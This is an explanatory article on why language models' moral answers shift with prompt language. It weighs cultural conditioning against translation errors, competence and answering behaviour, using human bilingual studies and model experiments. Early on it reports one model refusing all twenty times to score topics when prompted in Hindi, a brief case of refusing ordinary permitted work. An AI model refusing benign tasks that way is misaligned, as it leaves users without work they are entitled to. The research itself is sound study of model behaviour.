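# Why language models' moral judgments change with prompt language, and how to separate language effects from cultural ones

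## What varies with prompt language, and why the cause is hard to see

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can answer in dozens of languages. In many of these, people ask them moral questions, such as whether abortion is acceptable, whether to report a friend, or what a grown son owes his parents. The same model often gives a different answer when the prompt language (the language of the question) changes, even if the question has been translated carefully. Researchers disagree about the cause, which matters for deciding what to do next. Absorbing the outlook of Arabic speakers, if it is a problem at all, is a different kind of problem from misreading a clumsy Arabic sentence.

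In a small 2026 test, four models then close to the frontier scored sensitive topics from 0 to 100 on how much each matters to society and how much good it does. The models were OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-mini and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Under Arabic prompts, scores for homosexuality, premarital sex and abortion generally fell, while scores for Islam, Christianity and religion in general mostly rose. The direction was much the same across models. Scores for gender equality, democracy and free speech moved comparatively little. Under Chinese prompts, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 gave homosexuality rather high scores. Sonnet 4.6 scored nearly everything between 60 and 70, except in Hindi, where it refused all twenty times.

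The Arabic scores seem to reflect culture, but most people would not have predicted the Chinese scores from culture, and the Hindi refusals are not moral opinions. The test was also small, covering four languages and a short list of topics, and it reduced each judgment to one number. The two larger models varied more between languages than the two smaller ones (an average standard deviation of 6.0 and 6.9 points, against 4.2 for each of the smaller models), but the difference was not statistically significant.

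The question's wording is also a problem because it doesn't specify which society "society" refers to. A model that reads the question in Arabic may reasonably take it to be about an Arabic-speaking society. A high score for Islam would then describe that society correctly without showing what the model values. Also, twenty samples per question measure only how much the model's answers vary when the same wording is repeated, not how much the score would change if someone rephrased the question in Arabic. The variation from rephrasing is the noise floor, and a difference between languages means little unless it is larger than that.

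### How a model arrives at a moral answer

A language model learns in two stages. In the first, pretraining, it reads an enormous body of text, cut into word fragments called tokens, and adjusts billions of internal numbers to better predict the next token. The model uses the same numbers for every language, so what it learns from English text can affect its answers in Hindi, and vice versa. Agarwal, Tanmay and colleagues (2024) point out in *Ethical Reasoning and Moral Value Alignment of LLMs Depend on the Language* that most of the training text is English, and that models do well in a few languages with plenty of training text and worse in most others. Languages with little text available for training, such as Swahili, are called low-resource languages.

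In post-training, developers train the pretrained model further on sample conversations and on ratings of its replies, so that it becomes helpful, polite and unwilling to assist with certain things. Much of what looks like a model's moral character comes from this stage, but its effects may not carry over evenly between languages. A model may apply a rule learned from English conversations consistently in Spanish but inconsistently in Swahili, or apply it too often in Hindi. A moral answer in Hindi therefore draws on pretraining text in Hindi and every other language, and on post-training data whose language mix developers seldom publish.

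Researchers elicit such answers in roughly three ways. One is to ask the model for a verdict on a dilemma. *Do Moral Judgment and Reasoning Capability of LLMs Change with Language?* (Khandelwal, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) uses the example of Timmy, a software engineer who has promised to officiate at his best friend's wedding. On the day of the wedding, he finds a bug that endangers customers' privacy and that only he can fix. The model must say whether Timmy should attend the wedding or fix the bug, or say that it cannot decide. Because models sometimes favour an option because of its place in the list, Agarwal and colleagues ran each of four dilemmas in all six orders of the three options, five times per order, for a total of 120 runs per language.

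Survey scales, like the 0 to 100 score above, are quicker and allow comparison with human respondents, but they don't show the reasons behind an answer. Researchers can also describe a situation as a user would and ask for advice. This comes closest to how people use chatbots, but someone then has to classify each free-form reply by the same standard in every language. An item is any question, dilemma or survey statement given to a model.

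Many of the questions put to models come from two instruments designed for people. One is the World Values Survey, an academic survey of beliefs and values whose eighth wave began in January 2024. It has gathered the views of more than 450,000 people in 120 countries since 1981, on subjects from trust and immigration to gender equality, according to the Policy Institute at King's in *Understanding shifting values in the UK and the world*. Together with its European sister survey, it covered 92 countries or regions and over 156,000 people between 2017 and 2022, according to the European Values Study's *new dataset versions*. Researchers use these answers as a population benchmark for a model's answers. The benchmark groups people by country, however, and a prompt in Spanish does not single out Spain, Mexico or Peru.

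Moral Foundations Theory, from psychology, proposes that people everywhere share a few basic moral concerns (care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity) and that cultures differ in the weight they give each. A questionnaire measures these weights, and a later revision, built on data from 25 populations, splits fairness into equality and proportionality. *The five-factor model of the moral foundations theory is stable across WEIRD and non-WEIRD cultures* tested the older five-part scheme in 30 societies. The five parts held up, but individual items tracked their foundations differently in WEIRD (Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic) societies than elsewhere. The same statement may therefore not measure a concern equally well everywhere, and a language model's score on that statement has the same problem.

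### What else changes when the language changes

Switching a prompt from English to Hindi changes at least five things, even if the researcher means to change only one. The Hindi words have their own shades of meaning, and the model may understand them less well. They also call up different associations, drawn from different texts. The model will often write out its reasoning in Hindi too, unless the researcher sets the reasoning language separately, as an experiment with English and Chinese dilemmas does. The model may also become more or less willing to answer.

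The study by Khandelwal and colleagues shows how many technical problems can arise before values are compared. They translated nine dilemmas with Google's translation service, had native speakers of five languages check the results, and translated them back into English to see whether the meaning had survived. The checkers asked for changes to only a word or two per dilemma. But Hindi text breaks into more tokens than English, so the Hindi replies needed a limit of 4,000 tokens where English needed 2,000, and one of the three models, Llama2-Chat, could not handle Hindi within its limits. Arabic replies from two models broke off before the end, and the team had to drop Arabic. The remaining replies were machine-translated into English before scoring. The team still found moral verdicts that differed between English and Russian, two languages in which the models reasoned well. They speculated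 that the difference reflects the values of the societies concerned, but also offered other hypotheses.

Four explanations are in play:

- Cultural conditioning: a language calls up values that the model learned from text written by its speakers.
- Translation: the translated item asks something slightly different, and the model answers the question in front of it.
- Competence: the model understands or reasons less well in some languages, and its verdicts there drift or scatter.
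- Answering behaviour: the model refuses, hedges, agrees or uses a scale differently from one language to the next, so that the recorded answers differ where its judgment might not.

Several of these explanations can be true at once, and a single result is seldom enough to tell them apart. A lower score for abortion in Arabic fits the first explanation, but it could also occur because the Arabic word for abortion has harsher connotations, or because the model is more cautious about sex in Arabic.

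### People who judge differently in a foreign language

Psychologists had already found a version of this puzzle in people. In *Your Morals Depend on Language*, Costa, Foucart and colleagues (2014) randomly assigned 317 people in four countries to read the footbridge dilemma in their native language or a foreign one. The dilemma asks readers to imagine standing on a footbridge above a track where an oncoming train will kill five people unless they push a heavy man in front of it. Pushing him is the utilitarian choice, the one that saves the most lives, but most people refuse. Of those who read the dilemma in their native language, 20% said they would push him, compared with 33% of those who read it in a foreign language.

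Costa and colleagues ran a larger experiment, with 725 people, to test whether people simply answer more at random in a language they find hard. Only a fifth choose to push on the footbridge, so random answers would raise that figure towards 50% without any change in morals. The experiment added the switch dilemma, in which one diverts the train onto a track where it kills one person instead of five. Most people accept this, so random answers would lower the share who accept it. That share was 81% in the native language and 80% in the foreign one, while the share willing to push on the footbridge rose from 18% to 44%.

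Culture was the other possible explanation. Spanish-speaking societies are on average more collectivist than English-speaking ones, so perhaps reading in Spanish makes people think of the common good. To check this, the researchers tested native Spanish speakers with English as their foreign language, and native English speakers with Spanish as theirs.

| Share who would push the man | Dilemma in Spanish | Dilemma in English |
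|---|---|---|
| Native Spanish speakers | 19% | 47% |
| Native English speakers | 40% | 18% |

The figures are high where the language is foreign to the respondent. If Spanish brought a utilitarian culture with it, the Spanish column would be high in both rows. A Spaniard who would push the man when asked in English has not adopted English speakers' values, because English speakers mostly refuse to push when asked in English. Language therefore affects moral judgment here independently of its speakers' values.

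The effect is probably real, but a good deal smaller than that table suggests. In the larger experiment, the odds of pushing were about 3.6 times as high in the foreign language. *Decision-making depends on language* (Del Maschio, Crespi and colleagues, 2022) pooled 91 experiments with 13,886 people, about four fifths of the experiments on moral dilemmas and the rest on choices under risk, and found an odds ratio of 1.34. The prediction interval, the range in which 95% of similar new studies should fall, was 0.29 to 6.11, so many new studies could find no effect and some could find the reverse. *Moral foreign language effect and its moderating variables* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2022) put the moral effect at 0.23 standard deviations across 9,672 people. The effect was 0.32 for "personal" dilemmas such as the footbridge, where one lays hands on the victim, and there was no reliable effect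 for impersonal ones such as the switch. *Beyond Trolleyology* cites a meta-analysis in which even the personal effect fell below the usual threshold for a small effect.

Some of the scatter may come from how well people know the foreign language. *Not all bilinguals are the same* (Stankovic, Biedermann and Hamamura, 2022) found a weaker effect among people who rated their own reading skill higher. *Bilinguals on the footbridge* (Teitelbaum Dorfman, Kogan and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 57 experiments and found that the effect on personal dilemmas was fairly consistent at intermediate skill and erratic at high skill. Del Maschio and colleagues found no influence of proficiency, so the question is not settled. The size of the effect matters less for separating language from culture than the crossed table does.

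The mechanism is also disputed. Costa and colleagues favour an emotional explanation, in which words learned in a classroom stir people less than words learned at home, so the thought of pushing a man horrifies them less. Geipel, Hadjichristidis and Surian (2015), in *The Foreign Language Effect on Moral Judgment*, found that a foreign language dulled emotion in both dilemmas but changed judgments only on the footbridge, and that the dulling did not account for the change. They propose that a foreign language gives people poorer access to the norms they grew up with. If they are right, language and culture are somewhat harder to separate, because the language affects how much of a person's culture comes to mind, even though the culture itself stays the same.

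### Bilinguals who answer surveys differently

Other research finds effects that do look cultural. Psychologists use the term "frame switching" for bilinguals moving between two sets of norms when they change language, and "cultural accommodation" for survey answers shifting towards the culture of the survey's language. *The motivating effect of monetary over psychological incentives is stronger in WEIRD cultures* describes an earlier survey of managers in Hong Kong. Those who answered in English rated tradition and conformity as less important, and achievement and pleasure as more important, than those who answered in Chinese. This made their answers closer to those of American managers.

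The largest test is by Harzing (2005), in *Does the Use of English-language Questionnaires in Cross-national Research Obscure National Differences?* It surveyed 3,419 students in 24 countries, giving half the students in each country a questionnaire in English and the other half one in their native language. Differences between countries were larger in the native-language version on 64 of the 68 items. There are two reasons to be careful about attributing this to culture. First, eight of the items were about why students chose their elective courses. Harzing had included these as culturally neutral, yet the effect was only slightly weaker for them. Second, everyone who answered in English read the same text, whereas the native-language groups read 18 different translations. Harzing argues that translation slips in single items or languages could not much affect the overall result, but such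 slips add to the measured differences between countries rather than cancelling out.

Behaviour is harder to explain away than ratings on a scale. The incentives paper also reports an experiment in which researchers randomly assigned 2,065 bilingual people in India to do an image-rating task in Hindi or in English. Some participants earned extra money for extra work, while others read a message about a social norm. Money outperformed the norm message by 27.0% in Hindi and by 51.8% in English. The researchers interpret this as a sign that English brings to mind a more money-minded culture.

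That may be so, but English was presumably a foreign language for most of these participants, and *Foreign Language Effects on Judgment and Decision Making* (2026), a review chapter, concludes that using a foreign language can make people less sensitive to social norms. If the norm message was weaker in English for that reason, money's advantage over it would grow even without any influence from American or British culture. Only the crossed design can separate the two explanations, and it would need native English speakers to do the same task in Hindi. Harzing's study also lacks this kind of comparison.

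Besides culture and foreignness, grammar and the way people use answer scales may also explain differences between languages. Pérez and Tavits, in *Language influences public attitudes toward gender equality*, assigned the interview language to 1,200 Estonian–Russian bilinguals and found more liberal attitudes in Estonian. They had predicted this because Estonian grammar, unlike Russian grammar, does not mark gender. Chee, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Answering tendencies on questionnaires*, gave 111 multilingual Malaysians questionnaires on matters such as stress and coping. Several scores were higher in Mandarin than in English, perhaps partly because people used the answer scales differently in the two languages.

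### Where the comparison with models fails

Agarwal and colleagues ask whether language models might show a foreign-language effect of their own. English supplies most of the training text, so one could call it the model's native language and every other language foreign. If the effect exists, answers should shift in the same direction in all the other languages, and furthest in the languages the model handles worst. Cultural conditioning should instead produce a different shift for each language.

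But the leading explanations of the human effect depend on people learning one language in childhood and the other in a classroom, whereas a model learns all its languages the same way, though from different amounts of text. The proposal by Geipel and colleagues comes closest to a mechanism that people and models could share, since a model might well retrieve a norm more easily in the language in which that norm appeared most often in its training data. In a model, however, this effect would be hard to distinguish from cultural conditioning.

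The human experiments also hold the person fixed. Costa and colleagues could assume that a Spanish student had the same upbringing and convictions whichever language the booklet was in. Khandelwal and colleagues note earlier findings that a model's expressed values vary with context more than a person's do. If so, the model may have no settled view for the prompt language to change, and a shift that would be remarkable in a student could occur in a model just from reordering the options. Crossing the languages is also difficult, because it would take a second model trained mostly on Spanish and otherwise like the first, and models from different developers differ in far more than their main language.

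The check on random answering, by contrast, transfers directly. An experimenter can use one set of items to which a model nearly always answers yes in English and another to which it nearly always answers no. If its answers in Swahili move towards an even split between yes and no on both sets, the model is probably guessing, and the shift can be explained without reference to the values of Swahili speakers.

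## The case that prompt language brings out the values of its speakers

Arabic speakers write most of the Arabic on the internet, largely for one another. Their advice columns, sermons and newspaper comments rely on unstated norms about matters such as what a son owes his parents or when a divorce is shameful. Learning those norms helps a model predict this text, including how an Egyptian advice column will continue. On the cultural-conditioning view, a model therefore gives the sort of answer usually found in Arabic text when asked a moral question in Arabic, and the sort usually found in English text when asked the same question in English.

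In *Investigating Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2024) hypothesise that models answer differently across languages because the training data contain different, sometimes conflicting, "knowledge" in each. They prefer the term "cultural trends" to "bias" because matching a population's views isn't necessarily a fault.

### The steps of the mechanism

The view needs all of the following to be true:

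1. The text in a language mostly reflects the norms of the people who speak it.
2. Learning to predict that text teaches a model those norms.
3. The model keeps the norms at least partly separate by language, instead of merging them into one set.
4. A prompt in a language brings out the norms that go with it.
5. Post-training leaves this arrangement standing.

AlKhamissi and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption about who writes the text is rough. People in Senegal write French too, some Egyptians post in English, and Egyptians don't chat in Modern Standard Arabic, the formal variety the researchers used in their prompts.

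The idea that models learn morals from predicting text has better support. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) compared base models, which have had only pretraining, with their post-trained versions. All seven base models already represented each of the five moral foundations distinctly, and post-training rearranged this existing structure.

Whether models keep each language's norms separate is much less certain. Because a model uses the same parameters for all languages, Arabic and English norms could blend into a mostly English mix. AlKhamissi and colleagues propose that the prompt language activates the part of the network that holds what the model learned in that language. They cite earlier work on such "subnetworks", but in their own experiment they examined only the models' answers.

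Post-training could also remove the link between a prompt's language and its speakers' values. If developers do most of it in English, the model may learn one way of answering moral questions and use it in every language. *The Limits of Simulated Societies* (2026) tested an open model, Llama 3.1 70B, at each stage of the post-training that turned it into Tulu 3. The model answered World Values Survey questions in the role of respondents from 12 countries, and the paper concludes that post-training erases variation between cultures. These tests varied the persona but not the prompt language. Still, if a model no longer answers differently for Egyptians and Americans when told whom to imitate, it seems unlikely to do so just because the prompt is in Arabic.

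Post-training can also add preferences. In *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, Bladon and Bent (2026) gave seven pairs of base and post-trained models short stories about clashes between two countries, such as one shooting down the other's aircraft, and asked which country had acted more justifiably. In English, the base version of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 showed no clear leaning for or against China, although Alibaba had pretrained it primarily on Chinese text. The post-trained version favoured China at odds of about 18 to 1. This counts against the simple explanation that pretraining on Chinese text produces sympathy for China, although Bladon and Bent concede that the base model may have had a leaning that their test couldn't detect.

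Bladon and Bent's results on prompt language give more support to cultural conditioning. All seven base models shifted towards China when the stories were in Chinese, and post-training did not reliably enlarge the shift. Most of these shifts were tiny, though. Qwen's, for example, would turn an even choice into roughly 53 to 47. Bladon and Bent also had the AI model Claude translate the stories into Chinese in the style of Xinhua, China's state news agency, and that style alone might tilt a model towards China.

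### Evidence from changing the prompt

AlKhamissi and colleagues tested this view by simulating the World Values Survey in Egypt and the United States. They picked 303 respondents from each country, pairing each Egyptian with an American of the same sex, age, class, education and marital status. They told four models to answer as each of these people, in English or Arabic. The models answered 30 questions in four wordings each, five times per wording, and the majority answer counted. The scores below, out of 100, measure how closely the models' answers matched the real person's, with partial credit for near misses. They exclude questions on which the two members of a pair agreed.

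| Model | Match with Egyptians, English prompt | Match with Egyptians, Arabic prompt | Match with Americans, English prompt | Match with Americans, Arabic prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 47.1 | 50.2 | 66.0 | 63.8 |
| AceGPT-Chat | 46.2 | 49.5 | 54.6 | 51.1 |
| LLaMA-2-Chat | 48.0 | 44.7 | 63.9 | 62.3 |
| mT0-XXL | 45.2 | 46.7 | 53.2 | 57.8 |

As the view predicts, GPT-3.5 and AceGPT-Chat matched Egyptians better in Arabic and Americans better in English, by two to three and a half points. But LLaMA-2-Chat matched Egyptians worse in Arabic than in English, and mT0-XXL matched Americans better in Arabic. The researchers attribute LLaMA-2-Chat's result to a lack of Arabic training text and mT0-XXL's to the difficulty of fitting many languages into one model. Both explanations may be right, but they appeal to the models' competence, and the view can't account for two of the four models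 without them.

The shifts are also small. Even when prompted in Arabic, GPT-3.5 matched Americans' answers far better than Egyptians', though American answers may be easier to guess. Because the persona already included a region, such as Cairo, the experiment measures the effect of using Arabic with a model already told to answer as a person from Cairo. An ordinary user who asks a question in Arabic gives no such instruction.

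*Cultural Tendencies in Generative AI* (Lu, Song and Zhang, 2025) tested the effect of prompt language without assigning the models a nationality. According to MIT Sloan's press release about the study, *Generative AI's hidden cultural tendencies* (2025), the researchers gave OpenAI's GPT and Baidu's ERNIE standard psychological measures of whether people put themselves or their group first, and whether they explain behaviour by a person's character or by the situation. Each model produced 100 responses per measure in each language. In Chinese, both models put more weight on the group and the situation than in English. They were also more likely to recommend an insurance slogan about "your family's future" over one about "your future". When the researchers instead told the models in English to take the role of a Chinese person, the answers shifted in the same direction, which is what we would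 expect if the role and the language draw on the same norms.

Sun and Wang (2025), in *The fragility of “cultural tendencies” in LLMs*, tried to reproduce this finding with eight models, including newer versions of GPT and ERNIE. Each of their four main experiments used 30 to 60 questions, compared with 4 to 12 in the original tasks. Sun and Wang found no overall effect of prompt language. GPT was sensitive to language in two of the four experiments and ERNIE in one.

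This is not quite a failed replication. Lu, Song and Zhang had not released their test items, so Sun and Wang wrote new ones and also made the models give reasons for their answers. In one experiment, they told the models to respond as an "average Chinese person" in both languages. If Lu, Song and Zhang are right about roles, that instruction would push the English answers towards the Chinese ones and hide the difference being tested. The effect also did not vanish altogether. Seven of the 32 combinations of model and experiment reached statistical significance, whereas chance would produce one or two if each involved a single test.

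The inconsistent results are still a problem for this view. These models should have learned broadly similar norms from Chinese text, yet the prompt language affects DeepSeek and Qwen in one experiment, Kimi and GPT in another, and no model in a third. The original result probably holds for some models and tasks, but if models generally became more "Chinese" when prompted in Chinese, the effect should be easier to find.

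Adding a second foreign language as a control can strengthen a prompting study. *Mapping Geopolitical Bias in 11 Large Language Models* (2025) asked models about tensions between the United States and China. Every model became more favourable to China in Mandarin, by an average of 0.84 points on the study's scale. In Portuguese, only 8 of the 11 moved that way, and the average shift was 0.12. If models simply behaved differently outside English, the shift in Portuguese should have been larger. However, the subject is political, and a model may reproduce what Chinese sources say about Taiwan without reproducing Chinese views on family duty. The paper reports only an association, not a cause, because it did not manipulate the training data.

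In *Whose Morality Do They Speak?*, Aksoy (2024) covers more languages and asks models about morals directly. Aksoy gave four models (GPT-3.5-Turbo, GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 and MistralNeMo) the revised Moral Foundations Questionnaire 100 times in each of eight languages, using the official translations. Language had a statistically significant effect on all six foundations, but with 100 repetitions even trivial differences become significant, and the noise floor is unknown. In follow-up comparisons, most differences between English and the other languages were not significant, with Spanish the main exception.

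The direction of the differences also fits poorly with cultural conditioning. All four models scored loyalty and purity higher in English, French, Spanish and Russian, taken together, than in Arabic, Farsi, Chinese and Japanese. *One Model, Many Morals* (Farid, Lin and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work that found loyalty, authority and purity especially prominent in several non-Western societies, which would suggest the opposite pattern. Llama 3.1 and MistralNeMo scored all six foundations lower in the second group of languages, which looks more like a general tendency toward lower ratings than a moral outlook. GPT-4o-mini fits cultural conditioning better in one respect, since it gave authority more weight in the non-Western languages. Aksoy concludes that models adapt to the nuances of each language, but the scores show only that the models vary between languages.

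### Tracing answers to the training text

None of these studies examined the models' training data. Farid and colleagues did, using OLMo-2-32B, a model whose training data is open to inspection, and OLMoTrace, a tool that searches the data for phrases from the model's responses. They traced 26,382 English and 6,072 Chinese responses to moral questions, plus 970 responses to dilemmas native to Arabic, Chinese, Hindi, Russian and Spanish. Only about 3.1% of the tokens in the English responses overlapped word for word with the matched training text, and the overlap was similarly low in the other languages, so the model was evidently not copying out moral verdicts.

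The matched sources differed by language. One large web collection, DCLM, supplied over 90% of the matched documents for English responses and 72–78% for Arabic, Hindi and Spanish, but about 51% for Chinese and 18% for Russian. Among documents with a web address, about 97% of those matched to English responses were in English, and 89% of those matched to Chinese responses were in Chinese. Sources for English, Chinese, Hindi and Russian responses came mostly from the corresponding cultural region. For Arabic and Spanish, the researchers often couldn't identify the region with confidence. The ten most frequent sources for Arabic were mostly English pages, as were the ten for Hindi.

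Different sources need not mean different values, so this result does not by itself show cultural conditioning. A Russian page and a Hindi page may both condemn lying to a friend, in which case the model would learn the same norm from each. Moreover, because OLMoTrace matches wording, a sentence in Hindi can hardly match anything except Hindi text. The close match between response language and source language therefore follows largely from the method, and it partly explains the match with cultural region.

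Some of the matches may have little to do with morals, since a considerable share of those for Chinese responses came from StarCoder, a collection of computer code. To show a difference in values, someone would have to read the matched documents and check whether the model's verdicts follow what they recommend. Farid and colleagues say that a match does not establish that a document caused a judgment. In a separate analysis of another model, they found largely similar moral reasoning across languages.

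### Changing the training text itself

Training experiments can provide stronger evidence, because they keep the question fixed and change the model's training text. If two copies of a model differ only in their training text and answer the same Chinese question differently, translation can't be the reason, since both received the same words. Differences in language competence are harder to rule out, because training on more text in a language also makes a model better at that language.

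In *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-2-13b additional pretraining on news that the Chinese state had scripted or curated, then compared it with the original model. After as few as 6,400 documents, the retrained model's answer in Chinese was the more pro-government of the two nearly 80% of the time. The effect carried over to other languages, most strongly to those with similar writing systems. So training text can change a model's judgments, and the change is only partly specific to the language of that text.

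The result supports the mechanism but casts doubt on the phrase "values of its speakers", because state media express what a government wants people to read, and Chinese speakers may or may not agree. Waight and colleagues found that 1.64% of the Chinese documents in an open training collection matched state-coordinated media, as did up to 24% of those that mention political leaders or institutions. They also found that, across 37 countries, models answering in a country's main language favoured its government more where the media were less free.

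Even without censorship, some speakers write far more than others. The models that AlKhamissi and colleagues tested matched educated and upper-class respondents better than the rest. A prompt language may therefore bring out the values of those who publish in it. The experiment also concerned attitudes to a government, which text praising that government is well suited to change, so 6,400 documents might not change views on abortion as much.

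AceGPT-Chat, one of the models in the Egyptian and American comparison, allows a rougher test because it is LLaMA-2-Chat trained further on Arabic and English text. With Arabic prompts, the match with Egyptians rose from 44.7 to 49.5 after this training, but the model may simply have become better at understanding Arabic. English prompts avoid this problem, since both models handle English. With English prompts, the match with Egyptians fell from 48.0 to 46.2 on the score with partial credit but rose from 25.6 to 28.8 when only exact matches counted. The match with Americans dropped by about nine points in English and eleven in Arabic. The extra training clearly made the model's answers less like those of Americans, but it is less clear that it made them more like those of Egyptians.

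In *The Echoes of Multilinguality*, Choenni, Lauscher and Shutova (2024) worked mostly with mT5-small, a very small multilingual model. They trained it further on the same passages from Wikipedia, the Bible or the Quran in Farsi, Korean, Hindi or Russian. They then tested it in 13 languages on 237 statements based on the World Values Survey, comparing the probabilities of two ways to fill in a blank. On average, only 14% of the changes in its answers were unique to one training language.

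A defender of cultural conditioning can accept that figure, because the study varied the language while holding the content fixed. The passages were translations of one another, and a Korean translation of the Bible doesn't show what Koreans think. It is harder to explain why content seemed to matter so little. When training in two different languages changed the same answer, fewer than 5% of the most influential training sentences were translations of each other, and Choenni and colleagues suggest that the meaning of the text may not be the main reason for the changes. As few as 2,000 sentences of scripture changed between 9% and 43% of the answers, depending on the languages, but the model was so small that many of those answers were probably close to chance to begin with.

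The most informative comparison would keep the language fixed and vary where the text came from. *Scaling, Simplification, and Adaptation* (2025) did this with small models, pretraining some on machine-translated text and others on native text. The models trained only on translations did worse on tasks that need cultural nuance, such as detecting toxic language. Native text seems to contain information that translations lack, though that information may be about insults as much as norms. The next step would be to ask both kinds of model moral questions. If the cultural conditioning explanation is right, a model that learned Hindi from translated English text should make moral judgments closer to those found in English text, even when it answers in fluent Hindi.

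### What the view predicts

If prompt language brings out the values of its speakers, a model's answers should move towards those values. Shift size, the distance between an answer and the model's English answer, can't show this, because misreading the prompt can also produce a large shift. The relevant measure is directional alignment, which is how much closer the answer has come to a population benchmark such as the World Values Survey, and is negative if the answer has moved away. A misreading might bring an answer closer by luck, but probably not in many languages. Defenders of the view could explain a poor result by saying that the model learned the values of published text instead of those of the population. That may be true, but they should say before the test which of the two they expect the answers to match, because otherwise no result could count against the view.

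If cultural conditioning is right, adding a country label (a statement that the user comes from a named country) to an English question should have a similar effect to asking it in that country's language. The effects needn't be equal, since Arabic is not specific to Egypt. But if an Egyptian label moves answers towards Egyptian values and Arabic does not, the model has learned those values and the language fails to bring them out, which is hard to reconcile with cultural conditioning.

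The shift should also survive a better translation. *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) offers some support for this from politics. It compared the official Spanish and French versions of a 62-item political questionnaire with fresh machine translations. The shifts between languages were nearly the same either way, with correlations of 0.94 or higher, so one translator's wording errors can't explain them. But if Spanish has no close equivalent for an English term, both translations will have the same flaw, and the shift may survive because of that flaw rather than speakers' values. Native-origin items, those first written or judged in the language under test, can avoid this problem.

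## The case that translation changes the question

English speakers call both a lie and a miscalculation "wrong". French usually has separate words for the two, so a translator must decide which sense the author meant. *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation* (Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues, 2026) describes a test item in which machine translation turned the answer "Wrong" into "Faux", which means false or incorrect. This changed the moral judgment in the English item into a factual one. The item was solved in English but not in French.

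On the translation view, many apparent differences in moral judgment arise because the model receives a different question in each language, and it may be applying the same moral standards to both. Even a good translator has to add or drop some meaning where two languages divide up moral vocabulary differently.

Translation can also explain why models from different companies often shift in the same direction, which at first looks like evidence of culture. The models all read the same translated text, so a flaw in it can push them all the same way. But unrelated errors in different items should raise some scores and lower others, and mostly cancel out in an average. To shift the average for a whole questionnaire, a translator would have to repeat the same choice across items, for instance in a phrase that appears in every one.

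### How an item changes in translation

The labels on an answer scale appear in every item. French questionnaires often translate "strongly agree" as "tout à fait d'accord", which is closer to "completely agree". A person with one small reservation might choose the English label but not the French one, and so look more moderate in French. A model could plausibly do the same, though this is an illustration, not a measured effect.

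A translation can preserve a text's meaning but change its register, the level of formality or coarseness. Skórski (2026), in *Moral Semantics Survive Machine Translation*, had Claude Sonnet 4.6 translate about 50,000 English social media posts into Polish, with instructions to render "wtf" as "kurwa", a full obscenity in place of an abbreviation. Other posts came out softer than the originals. If a model judges people partly by how they talk, either change could affect its verdict.

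Lost or reversed negations do more damage. In one of Thellmann and colleagues' examples, "without resolve" became "with decision" in Slovenian. In another, the model had to judge two actions. The English options "Not wrong, Wrong" and "Not wrong, Not wrong" were identical in the Slovenian version, so a model could no longer answer that only the second action was wrong. Anyone comparing the answers might conclude that the model is more lenient in Slovenian.

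A single scenario can contain several such errors. *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (Samway, Takagi and colleagues, 2026) includes a scenario in which a government puts people in its hurricane shelters under surveillance, arguing that this "deters criminal activity". The Romanian version has "determină" ("causes"), so the government seems to argue that surveillance causes crime. In the Chinese version, the hurricane leaves much of the country without 权力 (political power), where the English meant electricity. The Romanian error makes the surveillance harder to defend, while the Chinese one might make it easier, since a country without functioning authorities arguably has more need of emergency measures.

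Occasionally the two versions have nothing in common. Lin, Liu and Li (2026), in *The Translation Tax Is Not a Scalar*, checked 228 questions from the Chinese edition of MMLU, a widely used exam-style test, and found that two of the history questions were entirely different from the English questions with the same number.

### What the usual checks miss

The most common check is back-translation into English, ideally by a second translator who can't see the original. Khandelwal and colleagues used back-translation on their dilemmas. It works well for gross errors. For example, the two mismatched history questions shared almost no wording with the originals after back-translation. But a back-translator can accidentally hide an error, for example by turning "Faux" back into "Wrong". A back-translator can also introduce new errors, so a poor match doesn't prove that the first translation was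 bad.

Researchers often apply the check to only a few items. *Geometry of Values* (2026) translated moral dilemmas with Google Translate and checked a small sample by back-translation and with native speakers, so it says that its results don't test whether the dilemmas have the same moral meaning in each culture. *RealityTest* (2026), a study of how people probe whether they are talking to an AI, back-translated all its survey materials and also asked participants how clear the scenarios were. Only 2.2% of the ratings were low, with no significant difference between languages. But a mistranslated question can still be clear to the reader, so the paper is right to warn that translation may have affected the Chinese and Hindi responses.

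Embedding similarity automates the comparison. An embedding model converts each text into a long list of numbers, and texts with similar meanings should get similar lists. Some models, such as LaBSE, work across languages and can compare an English sentence directly with its Swahili translation. But a sentence and its negation may also get similar lists, because they share their topic and nearly all their words.

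In October 2026, Wang and Hu, in *When Opposite Premises Translate Identically*, published a way to expose this weakness without anyone having to read the target language:

1. Take a short English statement, such as one saying that a refrigerator does not cause ham to cook.
2. Reverse it by adding or removing the "not".
3. Translate both statements separately.
4. Look for pairs that come out identical. One sentence can't mean both things, so at least one of the two translations must be wrong.

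Wang and Hu tested three translation systems on 710 Swahili pairs, and the systems gave a statement and its opposite the same translation in 63, 113 and 67 cases. In Spanish, no system did this more than five times. Wang and Hu then ran the usual checks on the identical translations. For the system that produced 113, LaBSE accepted 78 as faithful to both the statement and its opposite. An automated back-translation check accepted only 3 of the 113, but it accepted 14 of the 67 from another system. In a separate test, LaBSE always told correct translations from unrelated sentences, but in some languages it did barely better than guessing when the only difference was a negation.

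The rates probably don't apply to moral questionnaires, because the statements were artificial, many had underscores between words, and the systems translated them without context. Wang and Hu also didn't test a general-purpose language model as a translator, and one may well do better. LaBSE's insensitivity to negation matters more, because researchers often cite high similarity scores as proof that a translation is sound.

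Bilingual reviewers can notice a lost "not" or an insulting tone, but some are stricter than others. In Lin and colleagues' study, one author reviewed 50 Chinese questions that a language model had rewritten to sound more natural and passed 49, while an independent reviewer passed 46. The independent reviewer's objections included confusions between state and nation and between half-sister and stepsister. Confusing half-sister with stepsister would change the moral problem in a question about whom someone may marry. In Li, Kang and De Bie's *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language* (2026), two reviewers agreed that the moral framing survived, which is fairly good evidence, but only for the sample they read.

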